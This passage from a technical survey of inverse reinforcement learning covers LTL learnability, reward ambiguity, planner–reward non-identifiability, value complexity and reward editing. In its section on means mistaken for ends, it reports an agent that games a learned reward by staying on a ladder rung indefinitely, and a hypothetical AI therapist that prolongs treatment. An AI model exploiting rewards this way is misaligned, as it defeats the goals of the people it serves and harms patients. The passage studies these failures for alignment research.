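Suppose the learner has found the correct specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic with the operators $G$, $F$, $X$ and $U$, and now has to train an agent to satisfy it in an unfamiliar environment. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of trials. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

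The proof uses two environments that look almost the same. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. In the first environment, one action leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, and the other leads to a trap with probability $p$. The second environment swaps the two actions. With probability $1-p$, either action leaves the agent where it is, and it can try again. The task is $F\,\text{goal}$, to reach the goal eventually. An agent that always picks the right action is certain to succeed, and one that always picks the wrong action is certain to fail.

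Until the agent has seen at least one move to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which environment it is in. To keep the probability of failure below $\delta$, it therefore needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. For $\delta=0.1$, that is 161 trials when $p=0.01$, 1,609 when $p=0.001$, and 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ could be smaller still, no number of trials chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on this problem, and the number of samples they needed also rose steeply as $p$ fell.

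A deadline changes the result. If the agent has only 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds at most 0.01 per cent of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. Yang and colleagues proved that a formula is learnable in their sense exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Reach the charger within 20 steps" and "stay off the lava for 100 steps" are therefore learnable, while "reach the charger eventually", "never touch lava" and "patrol the rooms forever" are not. The methods that learned the drying rule used episodes of limited length, so their tasks are learnable in this sense.

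An agent can also get a guarantee for a task without a deadline if it knows something about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. In the example above, an agent that knew that $p$ was at least 0.01 could safely stop after 161 trials. The theorem doesn't apply to classical IRL, where the learner knows all the transition probabilities and planning requires only computation.

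Many practical algorithms change the goal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes methods that turn a formula into an automaton with adjustable settings and train the agent on it. The agent's best policy matches the original formula only as the settings approach a limit they can never reach. Discounting has a similar effect because it favors reaching a goal soon, even when the formula only requires reaching it eventually.

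### Where each method puts the cost

The table compares the main families of methods from the earlier sections, with unstructured rewards in the top row.

| Form of structure | What a person supplies | Which cost falls | Which cost appears | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neural network) | Many recordings, or an environment for practice | Design work, exact planning | Demonstrations or practice | Routes on 200 million road segments |
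| Subtasks found in demonstrations | Features, and usually demonstrations in one common order | Practice | Search for the division | Surgical robot handling gauze, four stages |
| Task graph | The graph and a context label for every step | Planning, number of reward parameters | Drawing and labelling | Driving in a realistic simulator |
| Demonstrator who uses options | The options, or a short list of likely ones | None, but accuracy improves | Sum over hidden option sequences | Wikipedia game with about 150 options |
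| Demonstrator who plans a few steps ahead | A symbolic model and up to 20 possible goals | Planning before the first observation | New searches as evidence arrives | Cyberattacks, about $10^{30}$ states |
| Reward machine learned from behaviour | A limit on nodes and, in most versions, labels | Memory for long histories | Solver time, many visits after each history | Robot arm, 17.4 million states, three poses |
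| Machine or program with gaps | Everything except the numbers, plus rules for them | Demonstrations | Design work | Grid mazes, up to ten unknown numbers |
| Logical specification | Atomic propositions, often a grammar or templates | In some methods, planning for each candidate | Search among formulas | Real robot arm inserting pegs |
| Program written by a language model | States in a readable form, sometimes a task description | Demonstrations | Language model calls, training after each revision | Simulated humanoid body |

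The environments in these tests are sometimes enormous, but the structures are small. The experiments therefore support the claim that a small structure can make a large environment manageable. They provide much less evidence about rewards that need a large structure, such as one covering everything a person does in a week.

Moving work elsewhere can still be worthwhile if the result is reusable. Klissarov and colleagues judge a learned hierarchy by whether its benefits eventually outweigh the computation and experience used to discover it. A labelling function for a kitchen works for everyone who cooks there, so many learners can use it once it is written. A reward machine for one person's morning routine may have only one user, and the search for it has to be repeated if the routine changes.

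### When the structure is wrong

A learner that can choose only among rewards of one form will find the best reward of that form, even if the true reward has a different form. Suppose a driver takes the road past a school on 10 per cent of trips when children are arriving and on 70 per cent of trips at other times, and half the recorded trips are in each group. If the reward can't depend on the time of day, the learner will estimate that the driver takes this road on 40 per cent of trips. With 100 trips, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 trips, it falls to about 0.5 points, but the prediction is still wrong by 30 points for both groups.

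The same data can reveal the mistake if we also fit a more flexible model. A model with a separate probability for each time of day fits the trips better by about 0.2 units of log-likelihood per trip. Over 100 trips, the recordings are about 800 million times as probable under this model. We can therefore check a structured reward by comparing it with a more flexible one on new demonstrations. If the flexible reward predicts them much better, the structure has probably left something out.

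This check works only if the recordings contain the missing variable or something closely related to it. If nobody recorded the time of the trips, the driver's choices look like random variation around 40 per cent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent with an unsuitable hierarchy receives less reward than another agent might, and researchers can measure the difference. An IRL learner has no true reward to compare with, so if a structure fits the recorded behaviour fairly well, the error can go unnoticed until the situation changes.

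## Does a structured reward reveal what the demonstrator values?

A structured reward can predict a person's behaviour well and still misrepresent what they want. The error hardly matters to a taxi company that only needs to forecast routes, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know the driver's reasons, or who trains a machine on the reward and deploys the machine in a new setting.

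### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose the learner has unlimited recordings and the correct model of the demonstrator. It still can't distinguish a reward $R$ from

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. This is potential shaping, the ambiguity that AIRL has to deal with. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, this is the only change that is sure to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

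Cao and colleagues worked out how much of the reward remains undetermined when the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward table has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so they provide only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for the value of each state.

A reward machine reduces this freedom without removing it. If the potential depends only on the active node, the shaped reward is another reward machine with the same nodes and arrows. For the hallway patrol, take $\gamma=0.9$ and give the nodes $u_0$ to $u_3$ potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

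| Active node | Next room | Original reward for reaching it | Shaped reward for reaching it | Shaped reward for any other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $u_1$ | B | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| $u_2$ | C | 0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| $u_3$ | D | 1 | −2 | −0.3 |

Both machines lead to the same patrol, step for step, but someone reading the second would conclude that the patroller likes rooms A, B and C and dislikes room D.

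The two machines no longer produce the same behavior when the agent plans with a different discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent trained on the original machine keeps patrolling. Under the shaped machine, the agent never starts, because a full round from D has a value of about −0.10, while waiting in the hallway has a value of 0.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause this kind of failure. After any such change, some rewards that fit the same behaviour are at distance 1 from each other, the maximum on their scale from 0 to 1.

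The same happens when the transition probabilities change, if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose a move reaches room B 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips. A reward of 1 for arriving in B then has the same average as a reward of 0.8 for attempting the move, whether or not it succeeds. If the move works only half the time, the averages become 0.5 and 0.8. These are worst-case results, so a particular learned reward may still transfer well, but the demonstrations can't guarantee it.

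Restricting the form of the reward can help. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward depends only on the state and action, their argument about transition probabilities no longer applies. If only one transition earns a reward, their argument about discount factors no longer applies either. Allowing only one arrow of the patrol machine to carry a reward would exclude the shaped version above. But the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Even then, it may not be enough if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, because a patroller who earns the point at B walks the same round as one who earns it at D.

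### Watching the same goal in two settings

Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two demonstrators who share a reward but have different discount factors or environments can identify that reward up to an added constant. The unknowns are the state values in each setting, so a nine-cell grid with four moves has 18 unknowns, and comparing the two policies gives 36 equations. The solution is unique, apart from the constant, as long as the actions affect the transitions in sufficiently varied ways. In the patrol, a second demonstrator with $\gamma=0.99$ who still walked the rounds would rule out the shaped machine.

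*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two and for three demonstrators, and notes that one degree of freedom remains no matter how many policies the learner observes.

The settings must differ enough to be informative. If they are almost the same, many of the equations nearly repeat each other, and small errors in the estimated action probabilities become large errors in the reward. Human demonstrators add another problem, because nobody can set a person's discount factor and two people rarely have exactly the same reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the earlier results on ambiguity all assume exponential discounting. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so a short delay lowers the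 value of a reward a lot and each further delay lowers it less.

### The planner and the reward

All these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps a reward to a policy and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. Even with perfect observation, the learner sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

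Their argument has five steps:

1. **Any reward fits.** For every reward there is some planner that produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$.
2. **Some of the pairs are absurd.** One combines that indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both parts of the second, so that the person seeks the lowest reward and gets it.
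3. **The absurd pairs are short.** Measure each pair by the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits, and run its planner on its reward to get $\pi$. A few more lines turn $\pi$ into one of the absurd pairs, so that pair is at most a few lines longer than the shortest one.
4. **The opposite values are equally short.** Change the sign of the intended reward, and add a line to the planner that changes it back. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.
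5. **The intended pair is probably longer.** It has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to reproduce such differences.

Steps three and four hold for any programming language that can express these simple operations briefly. Step five is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements. Even without this conjecture, the fourth step is a serious problem, because favoring short descriptions doesn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

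The taxi driver who reaches landmark B by way of work may want to get to B and plan with familiar routes. The same recordings also fit a driver who plans flawlessly and wants to make exactly these turns, or one who wants to avoid B and gets every decision backwards. Observing the driver in more cities doesn't help, because behaviour in each city still depends on both the planner and the reward. An assistant acting for the driver can't avoid the problem by being cautious either. Whatever it does, it falls short under some reward by at least half the largest possible amount.

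### What this means for symbolic priors

Many structured methods prefer small automata or short formulas. DISS, for instance, adds the size of an automaton to a penalty for explaining the demonstrations badly. The size term measures the complexity of the task but not of the planner, which the designers chose in advance to be the maximum causal entropy model. Fixing the planner excludes the absurd pairs of planner and task, so the preference for small automata is needed only to choose among tasks.

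The form of the reward can also exclude some absurd answers. The patrol machine gives reward only for entering labelled cells, so it can't give a separate reward for every recorded move. However, no limit on size can exclude opposite values, because changing the sign of every number in a reward machine, or swapping the success and failure nodes of an automaton, leaves the number of nodes and arrows the same. A learner that also inferred the planner, and chose the pair with the shortest total description, would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in full.

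Fixing the planner is also risky, because the reward then has to account for any habit the planner leaves out. If someone takes the scenic road home after working late purely out of habit, the learned reward can make that road look like something they value.

### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring values. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is that people usually choose the better of two actions, which rules out the driver who gets everything backwards.

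An assumption of this kind doesn't have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate proved that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds a reward with the correct optimal policies even if the action probabilities don't follow the exponential formula, as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. A driver who takes the detour on most days falls outside this guarantee. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance. In the worst case, neither learner can tolerate even a slight error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, for the reasons given above.

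Another approach is to build known biases into the planner, as BIHRL does with familiar routes. Skalse and Abate describe similar work on hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward and a better model reduced them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data but ran into significant practical difficulties.

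People can also provide evidence other than demonstrations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each source leaves undetermined, given unlimited data and a correct model of the person:

| What the learner observes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
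| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards that no trajectory reaches |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much about the reward because a fragment can be a single step, and how often a person prefers one step to another shows how much the two steps' rewards differ. Noise in these choices is useful because a person who never made a mistake would reveal only which step is better, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues also proved that two data sources with different kinds of ambiguity narrow down the reward more together than either does alone.

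The last row of the table depends on people judging a fragment only by the reward it contains, but in practice they also consider where the fragment leads.

### Means mistaken for ends

A chess player protects the queen only because it helps them win. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses this example to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. In an MDP, this is the difference between reward and value, since only the win has a reward.

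Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a learner mistakes means for ends. They model a person who scores a trajectory fragment by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in. The learner makes the usual assumption that the score contains only the rewards. If the person compares single steps, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so it measures how promising each state is rather than how good it is in itself.

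Even a little of this confusion can ruin the result. Their example has three states in a loop. The common state has a reward of 0, and an attempt to move out of it succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. A successful move leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

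With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the intermediate state. Under this reward, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns an average of 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true average is −1, the worst any policy can get.

Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a mixture of value, with weight $\beta$, and true reward, with weight $1-\beta$. (This $\beta$ is not the Boltzmann rationality parameter.) For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the agent gets the worst possible average true reward once $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, and they expect that rewards learned in practice won't be exact mixtures. But they identify two conditions that could make other environments dangerous: the agent can't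 visit the most rewarding states often, and it can stay indefinitely in a promising state that has little reward of its own.

The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and the game ends after the level is complete. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned to reward the first minute might repeat that exercise forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

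Hierarchical IRL deliberately creates rewards for intermediate states, so it has to stop agents from collecting them repeatedly. HIRL's flags and the nodes of a reward machine can do this by recording that the agent has already reached a subgoal. Potential shaping is another safeguard, and Ng and colleagues show how to construct potentials from subgoals. In the three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, a potential of 5 at the intermediate state adds 4.5 when the agent enters, subtracts 0.5 for each step it stays and subtracts 5 when it leaves, so the agent never gains by staying. GRACE addresses rewards that are hard to learn from with a program whose reward rises steadily along an expert's trajectory. An agent could collect these rewards repeatedly too, unless the program rewards only new progress.

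These safeguards protect the agent's behaviour, but they don't show which rewards are for things the demonstrator wants for their own sake. Anna, who stopped for petrol on her way to the shops, wanted the petrol only so that she could drive. If she buys an electric car, an assistant trained on a reward machine with a petrol station node will still direct her to the petrol station.

Van Roy describes a choice model that tries to separate the two by learning both a reward function and a value function from people's comparisons. He also points out that a person may track different facts from those in the MDP's states, as the hallway patroller does.

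### Do human values have a compact form?

Structured IRL could recover a person's values only if a reasonably small structure can represent them. Whether that is plausible depends on how much of the person's values the learner is meant to infer. In 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning tries to infer everything a person ultimately cares about, accurately enough for a powerful AI system to maximise it. Narrow value learning tries to infer more limited goals, such as a clean house, many of which are means to something else. The experiments on structured rewards, from parking a car to setting a timer, are all examples of narrow value learning.

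Armstrong and Mindermann agree with writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics that human values are complex. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain something like a reward function, which genes largely specify, and that most of the rest of the brain learns during a person's life. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, so this innate part must be fairly compact.

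Even if Byrnes is right, the innate reward is not what most people mean by values. An adult's goals come from that reward and decades of experience, so one person may devote themselves to chess and another with similar drives to gardening. IRL observes the adult's behaviour. It would need a model of how a person learns over a lifetime to infer the innate reward, and such a planner is much harder to specify than a Boltzmann-rational one.

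*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences and utility functions leave out much of what values mean to people, and that some values can't be compared on a single scale. It proposes aligning an AI system instead with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. If that is right, a formula or program might be a good way to write down parts of such a standard, but one person's behaviour would be poor evidence of what the standard should be.

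The games that Davidson and colleagues translated into programs make it plausible that a compact reward can capture a single goal. They provide little evidence about whether a compact reward could also capture how one person weighs a career against a friendship.

### Reading and editing the reward

If behaviour can't settle the reward, people might correct it by reading it. Errors such as the missing order in GRACE's two-door rewards are easy to see once someone knows to look for them, but the evidence suggests that people often miss errors. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to judge whether sets of temporal logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve what they read, so they did better on valid rules than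 on faulty ones. Programs and diagrams may be easier to check than formulas, but that needs testing.

Careful reading also can't reveal information that the reward doesn't contain. The shaped patrol machine is easy to read but still gives the wrong impression of room D, and the smallest block-stacking machine doesn't distinguish success from failure.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose to make rewards easier to inspect and edit by learning them separately from any agent's policy. Their learner gives high scores to states that resemble expert data and, where negative examples are available, low scores to those. A separate adjustable function converts the scores into rewards. The reward then goes through a repeated cycle:

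1. Automated "red team" agents search for states where the reward breaks rules that people have set, while a "blue team" directs them to areas they have missed.
2. The system groups similar flaws, so that an expert can deal with many at once.
3. The expert corrects the reward, for example by adding examples or adjusting the conversion function.
4. Automated tests check that the correction hasn't caused new problems, and the expert gives final approval.

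The cycle could be useful because it doesn't rely on someone noticing an error by reading alone. Malomgré and Simoens also acknowledge that simple methods that compare a state with stored examples are easy to edit but often generalise badly, while neural networks generalise well but are hard to change in one place without making them worse elsewhere. They suggest dividing the reward into small modules and using a reward machine to switch between them.

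Their paper illustrates its proposal in a toy three-dimensional world but doesn't test whether experts would make the right corrections. A score based on resemblance to expert data also reflects the expert's habits. The taxi driver's workplace would get a high score, and an editor would need to know why the driver goes there to lower that score.
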